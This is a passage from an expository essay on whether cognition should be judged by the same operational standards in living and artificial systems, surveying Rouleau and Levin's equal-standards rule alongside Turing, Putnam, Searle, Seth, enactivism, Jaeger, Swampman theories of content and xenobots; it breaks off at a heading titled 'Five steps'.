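# Judging Cognition by the Same Standards in Living and Artificial Systems

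## What the equal-standards rule says and the terms it uses

Cognition is a general term for capacities such as learning, remembering, planning and working out what someone else believes. Psychologists have mostly studied these capacities in people and other animals, but researchers now also look for some of them in single cells, plants, neurons growing in a dish, materials and computer programs. This raises the question of whether the same test results should be enough to show that any system has a capacity, or whether a judge may ask for more evidence when the system has no brain or was built by someone.

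Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, argue that the same results should settle whether a system has cognition, whether it is living or artificial. Part of their case is about vocabulary. When an animal changes its responses because of earlier events, biologists say that it has learned. When a slime mould (a single giant cell without neurons that spreads out as a network of tubes) does something measurably indistinguishable, biologists often call it only adaptation, as if that were a lesser thing. Rouleau and Levin offer no measurements of their own here, and the habit is not universal. One of the two papers they cite for it, by Dussutour, is titled *Learning in single cell organisms*. Still, usage does look uneven across their other cases. Immunologists speak freely of memory cells. Few scientists object to saying that software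 has learned something, though more object to "decision-making" or "intelligence" where there is no animal body. Materials whose present response depends on earlier inputs, such as some networks of nanowires, are mostly described in separate terms.

### The four claims

The remedy that Rouleau and Levin propose is the equal-standards rule, as it will be called here for short. It contains four claims:

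- How a system came to exist is irrelevant to its cognitive potential.
- What the system consists of is irrelevant too.
- Observers must infer cognition from responses that they can quantify.
- Each cognitive function needs a strict operational definition, so that intuition gets no chance to make exceptions.

A person can accept some of these and reject others. Someone might think that composition matters but origin does not, in which case a brain grown from cultured cells could think but a computer never could. Someone else might agree to judge by behaviour alone but rely on a general impression of it instead of stated criteria.

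Rouleau and Levin insist on stated criteria because of how people judge minds. Every inference about mental states relies on some analogy with human behaviour, the one case people know at first hand. People are moderately good at spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects moving at medium speeds through ordinary space, but they have no comparable skill with things that are very small or very slow, or with cells whose "problem" is to rebuild a missing limb.

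People make an origin-based exception, and so break the rule, when they withhold a cognitive term from a system that meets the criteria, or grant it to one that fails them, because of the system's origin or material. Rouleau and Levin mostly complain about withholding. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a preprint on measuring artificial systems, names errors on both sides. "Artificial mind blindness" means denying that a system has psychological structure because its material is not biological, and "artificial mind projection" means inferring a human-like inner life from fluent behaviour. The second error is broader than a mistake about cognition because it also covers emotion and suffering, but both replace measurement with an assumption about the kind of system being tested.

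### Origin, substrate, organisation and behaviour

An invented example shows how the terms differ. A snail pulls into its shell when someone taps it, but if the taps come every ten seconds, it withdraws less each time. This series of shrinking withdrawals is its behaviour. Its substrate, the material in which its processes run, is nerve and muscle. Its origin is an egg and, before that, a long history of evolution. Its organisation is the way its parts affect one another. In this example, each tap weakens the link between touch and muscle, so the next tap moves the muscle less.

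An engineer builds a robot snail. Its silicon circuit stores a number that drops with each tap and sets the size of the next withdrawal. The robot differs from the snail in origin and substrate, but at this level of description it has the same organisation and behaviour. The engineer then builds a second robot with a clock inside, which makes its withdrawals smaller as the minutes pass, whether or not anyone taps it. If someone taps both robots every ten seconds, an observer can't tell them apart. But if both are left alone for five minutes before the first tap, the first robot withdraws fully and the second barely moves.

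The rule includes the words "at this level of description" because two systems can match at one level and differ at another. *Integrating levels of explanation* (Davelaar, 2026) relies on David Marr's 1982 distinction between the computational level (what a system computes, and what for), the algorithmic level (the steps and representations it uses) and the implementational level (the physical parts that carry out the steps). Organisation belongs roughly to the algorithmic level and substrate to the implementational level. A claim that two systems have "the same organisation" has no clear meaning until someone says how finely they are being described.

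Rouleau and Levin call a function multiply realisable if different systems can implement it in different ways, and substrate-independent if it does not depend on any specific structure, material or medium. Their example is computation, which cells and machines both perform, at different speeds and temperatures and with different energy needs, but often with indistinguishable outputs. Substrate-independence is the stronger property, because a function might be realised in many materials and still be impossible in another. Successes in varied systems therefore support a claim of substrate-independence but do not prove it. Davelaar treats the substrate-independence of cognition as an open question. If only neurons can implement human cognition, he writes, then the "cognition" that people see in silicon is something else, and may solve a different computational problem.

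Facts about origin and substrate could bear on a verdict in two ways. A fact is constitutively relevant to a function if it is part of what having the function is, and evidentially relevant if it only changes how likely it is that the system has the function. Suppose learning means a change in response that past input causes. The clock robot then does not learn, for a constitutive reason, since the taps have no effect on it. If a tester also hears that the robot came from a workshop that makes clockwork toys, that fact is only evidence. It should make her suspicious enough to try the five-minute wait, but under this definition a counting robot from the same workshop would learn as much as the snail does.

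Rouleau and Levin do not draw this distinction, and their wording allows two readings. On the weaker reading, a system's origin and composition are not part of what cognition is. On the stronger reading, a judge must also ignore them as evidence, because only measured responses may be used to support the inference. The tester would then have to disregard what she had heard about the workshop.

An operational definition states the test, the controls and the results that count for or against a function. For the snail and the robots, it might require that withdrawals shrink by half over twenty taps, and that they do not shrink in an untapped twin that has waited just as long. Rouleau and Levin repeat an old behaviourist point that even in animal research, experimenters always measure some chosen behaviour and never attention or decision-making itself. The choice of definition therefore matters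 a great deal. The clock robot would pass under a definition that left out the untapped twin, even if that definition were strict and applied equally to every system.

### What counts as cognition

Cognition has no agreed definition. *Mill and Mental Phenomena* (Bistricky, 2013) describes a field in which researchers have assumed for decades that they know cognition when they see it. Nearly everyone includes perception, memory, reasoning and concept formation, but emotion, comprehension and instinct are disputed. Cognition seems to involve processing information, but so does regulating blood sugar, which few people would call cognitive. A definition could also require some level of abstraction or sophistication, but that requirement is vague, and someone has to set the level case by case.

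Bistricky also reports Adams's stricter proposal that cognition requires states that can be true or false, and whose meaning originates within the system rather than in other minds. Bistricky notes that the computers of his day had no cognition by that standard. He defines cognition more loosely, as acquiring, transforming and using information structures in the direct or indirect service of goals or drives. He does not expect general agreement on this definition.

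Other writers draw the boundary much wider. In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) define cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, which includes cells and artificial agents from the start. They contrast this with the view that cognition begins only at some threshold, such as having a nervous system or handling symbols. They note that defenders of the threshold view worry that a permissive definition would include any system that responds to anything. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) start from a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, achieving a fixed goal by variable means. They place the setpoints of a homeostatic system at the bottom of one continuous scale of goals. On their view, blood sugar regulation, which Bistricky uses as an example of something hardly anyone would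 count as cognition, is plausibly a minimal case of it.

Levin is an author of both of these broad accounts, so they are not independent support for the rule. His paper with Pezzulo also declares that his laboratory receives sponsored research funding from a company that wants to work in bio-inspired AI. Neither the shared authorship nor the funding makes the definitions wrong.

The confusion has practical consequences. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (2024) calls it critical to reduce disagreements about language where work crosses disciplines or could affect society at large, and says both conditions apply to the development of intelligent systems, silicon or biological. Solé and colleagues try to avoid the need for a definition by placing systems in a space with several dimensions, such as spatial and computational complexity, and asking which regions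 are empty. The equal-standards rule permits a more modest approach, in which a judge sets aside the umbrella term and asks about one cognitive function at a time, meaning a capacity such as learning or planning, described by what it does. For example, an experimenter can test whether a slime mould's response to a bitter substance changes with repeated exposure, and changes back, even though there may be no generally accepted answer to whether it "has cognition".

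### Earlier versions of the idea

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, anticipated much of the equal-standards rule. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss as it stood, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. The machine does well if the interrogator guesses wrong about as often as before. Typing the messages separates physical from intellectual capacities, so that the machine isn't penalised for its appearance.

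Turing also argued directly against caring about the material. Charles Babbage designed an entirely mechanical general-purpose computer in the nineteenth century, and all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. Electricity therefore cannot be what matters, though people attached importance to computers and nervous systems both being electrical. Turing wrote that anyone looking for similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

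But Turing's game falls short of the equal-standards rule in some respects. Although it hides the body, it leaves the verdict to an interrogator's impression and doesn't operationally define any particular function. It also fits only things that can hold a conversation, which excludes slime moulds. Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does, and he called this a very strong objection. He answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass, so failing the game shows little about whether a machine thinks.

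The rule's other precursor comes from ethics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001) that substrate is morally irrelevant where it affects neither functionality nor consciousness. Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed this into two principles in their 2014 book chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Substrate non-discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what implements them. Ontogeny non-discrimination holds the same for beings that match in these ways and differ only in how they came into existence.

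Both principles sound like the first two claims of the equal-standards rule, but they assume that the two beings match, while Rouleau and Levin's rule is about how to establish a match. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that the substrate principle does not imply that a digital computer could be conscious, or that it could function as a human being does. They also treat material and history as relevant wherever these affect the result. For example, if a procedure during gestation causes a child to develop without a brain, that history is relevant to the child's moral status, but only because of its effect. A child who lacked a brain through natural causes would have the same status. This is close to the distinction between constitutive and evidential relevance, though they do not use those terms.

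### Cognition and consciousness

Rouleau and Levin use "sentience" to mean the capacity for subjective experience. Bistricky's definition of cognition includes unconscious processing, so by that definition cognition can occur without subjective experience even in people. For example, a person may unconsciously register faint anger in a face and decide to keep away.

The rule is weakest where Rouleau and Levin extend it to sentience. They grant that nobody can measure sentience directly, that it may be inaccessible even in principle, and that a system could produce the same functional outcomes without feeling anything. They argue that behaviour will have to serve as a placeholder, and that observers should at least use it consistently and charitably. Turing had made a related reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not credit a machine with a sonnet unless it wrote from emotions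 it had felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view means the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. He said the same applies to other people, whom everyone politely assumes to think.

The point about consistency is fair, but using a doubtful measure consistently does not make it accurate. Learning largely means a change in responses that depends on past input, so a good test comes close to measuring learning itself. A response is at most a correlate of feeling, and nobody has an independent way to check how well the two correlate in a gel or a program. The claim that material is irrelevant is also more contested for feeling than for learning. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on the nature of living organisms, and that computation may not be a sufficient basis for it. Someone could believe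 both claims and still accept that a computer program learns.

### Why the verdicts matter

Researchers' verdict on whether a system has cognition determines which tools they think of trying. If a tissue learns, methods from behavioural science might change what it does where direct engineering is slow or fails, and Rouleau and Levin hope for this in biomedicine. Researchers who wrongly concluded that a tissue learns would try to train something that cannot be trained.

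The connection to moral treatment is less direct. Rouleau and Levin write that for most of history, a person could tap on a thing and know roughly how to treat it. A metallic thud meant that it was fine to take apart, while something soft and warm called for more care. That test gives no clear result for a robot controlled by living neurons. A finding about the robot's cognition would not settle how to treat it either. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss two common grounds for moral status, sentience and sapience. By sapience they mean a set of higher capacities such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. Evidence of planning or self-monitoring may bear on sapience, but on their account, evidence that a slime mould learns would not by itself give anyone a duty towards it.

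## Whether material or origin belongs in the definition of cognition

Before testing for a function, an assessor has to define what counts as having it and decide whether that definition may mention what a system is made of or where it came from. In the example of the tapped snail and its counting robot, someone might define habituation, the simple kind of learning that the snail shows, as "a decline in response that repeated stimulation causes in a nervous system". By this definition only the snail habituates, but without the last four words the robot does too. Both definitions predict the same withdrawals, so more tapping won't help anyone choose between them, and the choice needs an argument about what habituation is.

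Philosophers and biologists have often argued that a system's material or origin matters, but mostly in relation to minds in general or consciousness, so anyone assessing learning or planning has to work out how much of each argument applies. Several of these arguments are about how processes are arranged, even though they seem to be about living material, and an assessor could look for that arrangement in any system.

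### Putnam's case against naming a material

In *Robots*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964) imagined a community of robots that speak English but know nothing about their own construction. When one of them sees something red, a component labelled flip-flop 72 switches on, and the robot reports that something looks red. After centuries of research the robots discover the component, and their philosophers argue about whether seeing red is the same as having flip-flop 72 on. Putnam thought it is not, and that a person's seeing red is likewise not the same as being in a brain state.

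Putnam's argument has two premises. The first is that a psychological theory identifies states by their relations to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour, without specifying their physical nature. For example, someone who knows an answer is disposed to give it if they want to, and someone who wants to give it is disposed to do so if they know it. The second premise, which he credits to Jerry Fodor, is that physically different structures can fit the same psychological theory. Three robots built from different parts could all say "I have the sensation of red" and mean the same thing by it. If both premises hold, it is a mistake to mention a particular part when defining a psychological state.

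The philosopher Kurt Baier attacked the first premise. He argued that some experiences are painful in themselves. But an engineer could take a robot that acts pleased when part of its body jangles and reprogram it to act hurt by the same jangling, so Baier concluded that the robot's state must lack something essential to pain. Putnam kept the robots' "sensations" in quotation marks because he had argued only that talk about them works like talk about human sensations. Baier's objection may hold for pain, but it has much less force against habituation, since it is hard to see what inner quality could be missing from a withdrawal response that shrinks with repetition.

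Another objection to ignoring material is that too many things would then qualify. *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds* argues that Putnam's advice not to discriminate between "soft" and "hard" bodies makes the category of conscious things too broad to mean anything. For cognitive functions, a strict definition avoids this problem because it still excludes systems like the clock robot, whose withdrawals shrink whether or not anyone taps it.

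The second premise is the thesis of multiple realisability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, philosophers used it in their most influential argument against the early view that mental states are just brain states. Putnam made that argument in a 1967 paper, later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He argued that if hunger were a particular physical state, every hungry creature would have to share it, including the octopus, whose brain is very unlike a mammal's. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one psychological term applies to both mammals and octopuses even though their physical states differ.

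That was an empirical conjecture, and many people have since doubted it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions the objection that if all examples of memory are similar, they may share a physical property. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that the comparison of species describes brains in more detail than mental states. The philosopher Rosa Cao illustrates their point with pain in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). If someone describes brains as loosely as people talk about pain, human and octopus brains have as much in common as human and octopus pains do. Closer inspection reveals differences between the brains, but it would also reveal differences between the pains.

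This objection is a good reason for an assessor to state how much detail her definition includes, but not to add the word "neurons" to it. The counting robot has no neurons, yet it habituates at the level of detail used in the snail example, so the second premise is safe to assume for functions that simple. It remains unproven for richer functions, such as everything that goes on when a person is hungry.

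### Definitions that settle the answer in advance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that it should be an empirical question whether a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to continue a passage) has a given competence. If the definition of the competence includes facts about its physical implementation in humans, a silicon system lacks it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. They conclude that researchers should define competences at the algorithmic level and leave out physical implementation.

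The logical step is sound, so anyone who disagrees has to question whether the matter should be empirical. Some ordinary terms are defined partly by a cause. Donald Davidson used the example of sunburn, which has to be caused by the sun. A burn from a lamp would not be sunburn even if no doctor could tell the difference, and nobody considers the definition unfair for excluding it. Perhaps memory is also defined partly by its cause.

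A requirement for neurons resembles the requirement that past taps caused the change in withdrawals, since both concern causes. The clock robot doesn't learn because it fails the second requirement. But a system of any material can meet that requirement, while only one kind of system can meet a requirement for neurons. Anyone who wants to include neurons in the definition therefore needs to explain what they contribute. Without that explanation, it would be simpler to call the snail's version "neural habituation" and keep "habituation" for what the snail and the learning robot share. Researchers could still distinguish the two cases and investigate which materials support the shared function.

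A definition of cognition can leave out what a system is made of and still include how it is organised, so it need not rest on behaviour alone. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model that used a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not deal with new sums. A model that had learned a general method would be competent, even if people use a different one. How much weight an unfamiliar method deserves is a question for the stage of excluding simpler explanations.

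### Searle and the powers of the brain

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle described a man who sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook that tells him which shapes to send out in response to which shapes. His answers are fluent, but he understands no Chinese. Searle's premises are that a program consists only of rules for handling symbols by their shape, and that someone can follow any such rules without understanding anything. He concluded that since brains do produce understanding, they must have causal powers that a system does not get just by running a program.

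The best-known objection, which is to the second premise, is that the man is only one part of the arrangement, and the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still would not understand Chinese. Critics replied that this only moves the larger system inside the man's head. The dispute continues, but it concerns understanding, which many cognitive functions do not obviously require. If the rulebook told the man to keep notes on earlier questions and let them change his later answers, the arrangement would learn in the same sense as the snail.

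Searle held that a mind requires the right causal powers, and any material that had them would do. He is easily mistaken for someone who thinks only flesh can have a mind, because he compared mental states with lactation and photosynthesis, which depend on particular biochemistry. But he allowed that Martians with different chemistry might have minds, and that people might build a thinking machine if they could reproduce the right powers. An assessor can't use his criterion, because he never specified the powers well enough for anyone to check whether a gel or a chip has them.

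### What carries over from Seth's biological naturalism

Searle named his position "biological naturalism". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, uses the name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His positive case starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Some of these predictions are about the state of the body and help keep it alive. Seth thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad. He says these positive arguments apply to consciousness, not to the brain's cognitive functions in general.

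Seth's negative case also applies to cognition to some extent. He argues that what a brain's parts do may be inseparable from what they are. For instance, a neuron may fire partly to protect itself from a build-up of damaging chemicals, in which case its signalling and its upkeep are one process. Some forms of intelligence might then depend on an organisation that only biological systems have.

But he also treats simulated thinking differently from simulated weather. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates rain, because wetness is part of what rain is. Intelligence is mostly a matter of what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be the real thing. Computers, for example, do play chess, or at least a version of it. Silicon may still never simulate some biological abilities accurately enough. If so, silicon systems will fail fair tests of those abilities,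 and the definition of cognition won't need a separate requirement that a system be alive.

Seth also rejects the view that only carbon-based life could be conscious. He allows that a living system made of some other material might have the processes he considers important.

### The enactive view and self-maintenance

Enactivists think of cognition as something a whole organism does with its body, and many reject the idea that it consists of computation over internal representations. One branch, autopoietic enactivism, ties cognition directly to life. An autopoietic system continually produces its own components and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A living cell does this by making the proteins and membranes it needs to keep making them, unlike a car factory, which doesn't produce its own machinery.

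The argument is roughly that cognition is fundamentally a way of being directed at things that matter to the system, and that things matter only to a system that must keep producing itself or stop existing. On this view, computers have no cognition, because they do not produce themselves and so nothing matters to them. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends a related thesis, that psychological states literally belong only to living creatures, because what behaviour signifies psychologically depends on the biological nature of whatever produces it.

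Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, objects to the first premise. If being directed at things in this basic way is already cognition, then cognition and biology have the same scope, and cognitive science has no subject matter of its own. He proposes separating directedness, which belongs to whole agents, from representation, which belongs to the mechanisms inside them. A simple creature can be directed at the food in front of it without representing anything. Representation also allows a creature to think about things that do not exist. Cognition might begin only with representation, in which case some living things would lack cognition and artificial intelligence would remain possible.

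The second premise has its own problem when the question is about a single function, such as learning. A snail that stops maintaining its cells dies and can no longer learn. A robot without electricity can't learn either, but nobody would include electricity in the definition of learning. To show that self-production is part of learning, and not just something snails need in order to learn, an enactivist would have to find a difference it makes to the learning itself. Seth's example of neurons that fire to protect themselves is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns how some neurons work, not what every learner must do.

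Self-production is a form of organisation, so an assessor who accepted the enactive view could check whether any system, living or artificial, rebuilds its own parts and boundary. She would judge bacteria more generously than usual and computers more strictly, but she would judge both by the same standard.

### Jaeger on agency

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, says that living matter differs from non-living matter in "organization rather than composition". He nevertheless concludes that programs are not agents and have nothing like animal or human cognition. His argument has three main premises, each with its own weak point.

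1. *General intelligence includes setting one's own goals.* This is one of seven abilities on Jaeger's list. He grants that reasoning, problem solving and at least some kinds of learning can take a formal shape that programs can handle. A program without goals of its own could therefore lack general intelligence and still learn, which is all that a test of learning asks about.
2. *Only a system that manufactures itself has its own goals.* The first of these goals is to go on existing, and nobody gave it to the organism. Yet evolution gave organisms much of what they pursue, and it isn't obvious why a goal that training instilled should belong to a system any less. Jaeger's answer would be that an organism keeps its goal going through its own activity. He also says that this natural agency requires no cognition, since bacteria have it. Agency and cognition are then different things, and he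 needs a further argument to get from the absence of one to the absence of the other.
3. *Algorithms do not manufacture themselves.* Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production to some degree, for example with operations that rewrite the program's own rules. He thinks that the imitation would stay incomplete, because computers keep software apart from hardware. In a cell, genes code for the enzymes that read and copy the genes, and those enzymes work only after they have folded up in a fluid that the whole cell regulates. This may be right about software. It would not apply to a robot or a chemical system that really did build its own parts, and Jaeger himself expects that artificial general intelligence, if it ever arrives, will come from a biological laboratory.

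Jaeger adds that algorithms cannot use common sense or handle ambiguous problems. These are claims about performance, and the programs he described in 2023 have changed a lot since then. An assessor should test for these abilities rather than define cognition in a way that assumes algorithms lack them.

### Functions that perhaps only living matter can perform

The arguments from self-production add a requirement beyond the usual cognitive functions. Cao argues instead that the usual functions, properly described, are already so demanding that few materials could carry them out.

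Cao challenges a thought experiment that several philosophers have used. A surgeon replaces someone's brain cells one at a time with chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the old cell did. The person goes on talking as before, so the material seems not to matter. Cao doubts that the chips could do their job. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also acts as a signal between them. A neuron's activity changes how it will respond later, so the chip would have to reproduce those changes too. It would also have to work fast enough, since many mental functions depend on responding in time. Evolution built new functions out of whatever was already there, and the brain's metabolism and its information processing became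 entangled. Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, has developed a similar position. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he tries to explain cognitive processes as based in living activity, and subjective experience as based in those processes.

Rosenberg (2018), in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, argues that Godfrey-Smith's account fails, largely because of the nature of metabolism and its division into modules. *Minds, machines, and molecules* accepts Godfrey-Smith's demand for fine detail but denies that only life can satisfy it. It argues that some existing molecular machines, such as computers driven by the random motion of molecules, resemble metabolism in their scale and randomness, and that artificial intelligence could be built on them. This argument is about sentience, but it would work at least as well for cognition.

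Artificial systems can also depend on fine physical detail. Seth describes experiments in which Adrian Thompson used a program to evolve the wiring of reconfigurable silicon chips. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

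The more serious problem is deciding how much detail belongs to the function. If everything that affects a neuron counts, hardly anything except a neuron will qualify, and Cao acknowledges that a very fine-grained functionalism pushes towards biological chauvinism. She therefore limits her doubts to the whole collection of states that make up an animal's mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, since fewer properties matter there and artificial systems have already had some striking successes. Most of the functions an assessor tests are of this narrow kind.

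Defenders of a biological view can accept that organisation is what matters and add that only living matter can have the right organisation. Seth takes this possibility seriously for consciousness. It might also be true of some cognitive functions, but that would not justify putting "living" into the definition. The word would be redundant if the claim is true, and if the claim is false it would exclude systems that have everything the function requires. This fits with Cao's remark, in a note, that the limits natural laws place on materials can perhaps be left aside if the issue is only how to analyse mental terms.

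Researchers can investigate the claim directly. Seth mentions measures of whether knowing about a system's small-scale parts improves predictions of its large-scale behaviour over those made from the large-scale description alone. Engineers design ordinary computers so that this knowledge does not improve the predictions. For brains, the question is still open, and the answer may vary from one function to another.

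### Levin's replies

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Michael Levin questions people who draw a sharp line between life and machines. He asks what they would say about a cyborg that is half human cells and half engineered circuits. He also asks why evolution, a long process of trial and error, should be the only way to make minds when engineers can use the same process and add rational design. Finally, he imagines an eloquent and personable visitor from space who looks metallic and may have had designers, and asks whether anyone would decide how to treat this visitor by checking its composition or origin.

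The visitor makes a good case against definitions that mention a material or an origin as such. The cyborg example is less persuasive, because a distinction can have unclear cases and still be useful, as with day and night. An enactivist could also ask whether and how far the cyborg produces itself, as she would of anything else. The point about evolution doesn't count against Jaeger's view, since he would presumably accept an engineered system as cognitive if it really were autopoietic.

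When people fall back on the claim that the machines built so far are nothing like life, Levin largely agrees, and he says that most of today's machines do not use life's architecture. But he thinks nothing prevents engineers from using it in new materials. Seth and Jaeger also think organisation is what counts, though they are far more doubtful that engineers will manage this soon.

Levin's account of cognitive terms complicates using the essay to support the equal-standards rule. He says these terms propose ways of interacting with a system, such as rewiring, training or persuasion, rather than state what the system is. The proposed interaction then works well or badly. On this view, "the gel learns" means something like "try training the gel". An assessor can test that, but a useful way of treating a system is not always an accurate description of it. For example, someone could keep the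 clock robot's withdrawals small by always waiting five minutes before the first tap, and might mistake this for successful training.

### Swampman and theories of content

Some philosophers think a system's past belongs in the definition of cognition, though none of the views so far includes it. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson claimed that Swampman recognises nobody, since he has never met anybody, and means nothing by the word "house", since he did not learn it from houses. Davidson did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

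The Swampman case is useful because it isolates origin. Swampman lacks a past, but he is made of the right material, is alive, and maintains himself. A biological naturalist or an enactivist would therefore have no reason to deny him a mind.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed theories in which the past matters for a more general reason, which is that thoughts can be wrong. A frog snaps at a small dark pellet as readily as at a fly. Its brain state seems to misrepresent the pellet as food, but we can't identify the error from the frog's present dispositions alone, because it responds to both in the same way. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan argued that frogs have such states today because the states helped earlier frogs when food was in front of them. Selection gave the state a function, which it fails to perform when the frog snaps at a pellet.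 In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied mainly on learning within an individual's life. An internal state that indicates some condition comes to control movement because it indicates that condition, and so acquires the function of representing it.

There are two main objections to the premise that content needs a history. First, many people find it absurd to say that Swampman has no thoughts when psychology would predict his behaviour exactly as well as Davidson's. Millikan accepts the odd result. She offers a theory of what thoughts are, as a chemist offers a theory of what water is, and doesn't think intuitions about impossible coincidences can refute it. The second objection is that functions don't need a history. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that the function of a part is what it contributes now to some capacity of the whole. On this account, Swampman's heart has the function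 of pumping blood, and his brain states can have functions too. But the account makes it harder to explain why the frog's response to the pellet is an error, which was the reason for bringing in history.

What these theories cover matters more to an assessor than whether they are true. They are theories of content, meaning what a state represents. A swamp-snail that appeared a minute ago would still habituate, because repeated taps would cause it to withdraw less each time. Swampman cannot remember his friends, because remembering them requires having met them, but he can learn a stranger's name this evening and remember it tomorrow. On Dretske's theory, he would also start to acquire states with content as he learned. So even if history belongs in the definition of some functions, the history required may be short.

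### Whether training counts as a history

A program trains a neural network by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal connections each time to reduce its errors. Suppose an internal state comes to influence the network's answers because it reliably occurs when, for example, a picture contains a cat. This looks very much like what Dretske described. It fits Millikan's account less well, since she starts from things that reproduce, but she also allows for functions that come from learning and from designers' purposes.

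The objection that people chose the goal of the training seems weak, because shepherds chose which dogs to breed, and the resulting tendency to herd sheep is still the dog's own. A better objection is that if a language model's states survived because they helped to predict the next word, they may represent only facts about words and nothing about the world. Selection theorists have the same problem with the frog, whose ancestors benefited equally from detecting flies, food and small dark moving things. In both animals and programs, a system's history often leaves several candidates for what its states represent.

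History-based theories therefore do not separate the living from the artificial. A trained network may well have the right kind of past, and Swampman lacks it despite being alive. The line between evolved and designed things has also become unclear. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, Bongard and Levin (2021) give the example of evolutionary algorithms, which generate random designs, score them against what people want and replace the worst with altered copies of the better ones. Engineers have used them to produce jet engines, robots and synthetic organisms.

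### Xenobots

The synthetic organisms in that list include xenobots, small clusters of frog cells that move on their own. Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported the first ones in 2020. An evolutionary algorithm tested body shapes in simulation, and people then assembled promising designs by hand from skin and heart muscle cells. Later xenobots formed by themselves from skin cells and swam with their cilia, tiny hairs that move mucus across the skin of a frog embryo. Levin's group has also made similar clusters, called anthrobots, from human windpipe cells, which normally stay in place.

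The common claim that nothing selected for the behaviour of these clusters is right for the later xenobots, since no frog ancestor survived by swimming as a loose cluster of skin cells. The first xenobots are a less clear case, because natural selection shaped their cells but an algorithm selected their body plans for performance in a simulated world. A definition that required only "a history of selection" would leave an assessor unsure whether these first xenobots qualify.

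Moving around is not enough for cognition. Suppose, though, that an experimenter found that a self-assembled xenobot responds less and less to a repeated vibration, while an undisturbed twin shows no such change. If the definition of habituation required selection for that behaviour, the xenobot would not qualify, but a robot bred by an evolutionary algorithm to habituate would. This requirement would also exclude much of human cognition, since nobody's ancestors were selected for reading or playing chess. Someone defending a historical requirement would have to appeal to the reader's learning, or to older abilities that reading draws on. The xenobot's cells might have suitable older abilities too. Either way, the xenobot's response changes because of past input, as the plain definition of habituation requires.

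### What each view lets an assessor exclude

An assessor can write a definition without settling these debates, but she needs to know what each view would require her to include or allow her to leave out.

| View | May leave out | Must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam's functionalism | Material and origin | How inputs, internal states and responses affect one another, at a stated level of detail |
| Searle | Any named material, and origin | Causal powers equal to the brain's, which he does not specify |
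| Seth | Material and origin, when the subject is cognition | Life, when the subject is consciousness |
| Autopoietic enactivism | Any named material, and whether the system had a designer | Self-production |
| Jaeger | Composition | Self-production, for agency and general intelligence |
| Fine-grained functionalism | Any named material, and origin | Timing, chemistry and other details, wherever they affect the function |
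| Millikan | Material | A history that gave the system's states their functions, for anything that involves content |
| Dretske | Material, and usually evolutionary origin | A history of learning, for anything that involves content |

No view in the table supports a definition that simply requires neurons or excludes silicon. An assessor has good grounds to leave both material and origin out of the definitions of habituation and other simple forms of learning, but should keep the requirement that past input caused the change.

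Abilities that involve content need more care, because saying that a chimpanzee or a program believes the box is empty means saying what one of its states represents. An assessor who defines this ability by present organisation alone has sided with Cummins against Millikan and Dretske, and she should say so. She can also word the finding more narrowly, for example by reporting that the system has a state that changes when the box is emptied and guides its search. Millikan and Cummins could both accept that report, and a reader who thinks beliefs need a history can then ask what the system's history was.

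## Writing a definition that names no kind of system

A definition that leaves out material and origin can still be too broad. The definition suggested earlier for the tapped snail excludes the clock robot by comparing each system with an untapped twin. But suppose an engineer builds a third robot, whose motor heats up with each withdrawal and pulls more weakly when hot. The taps cause its withdrawals to shrink, while its untapped twin stays cool, so the robot meets the definition even though the only change is that its motor got hot.

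### Five steps

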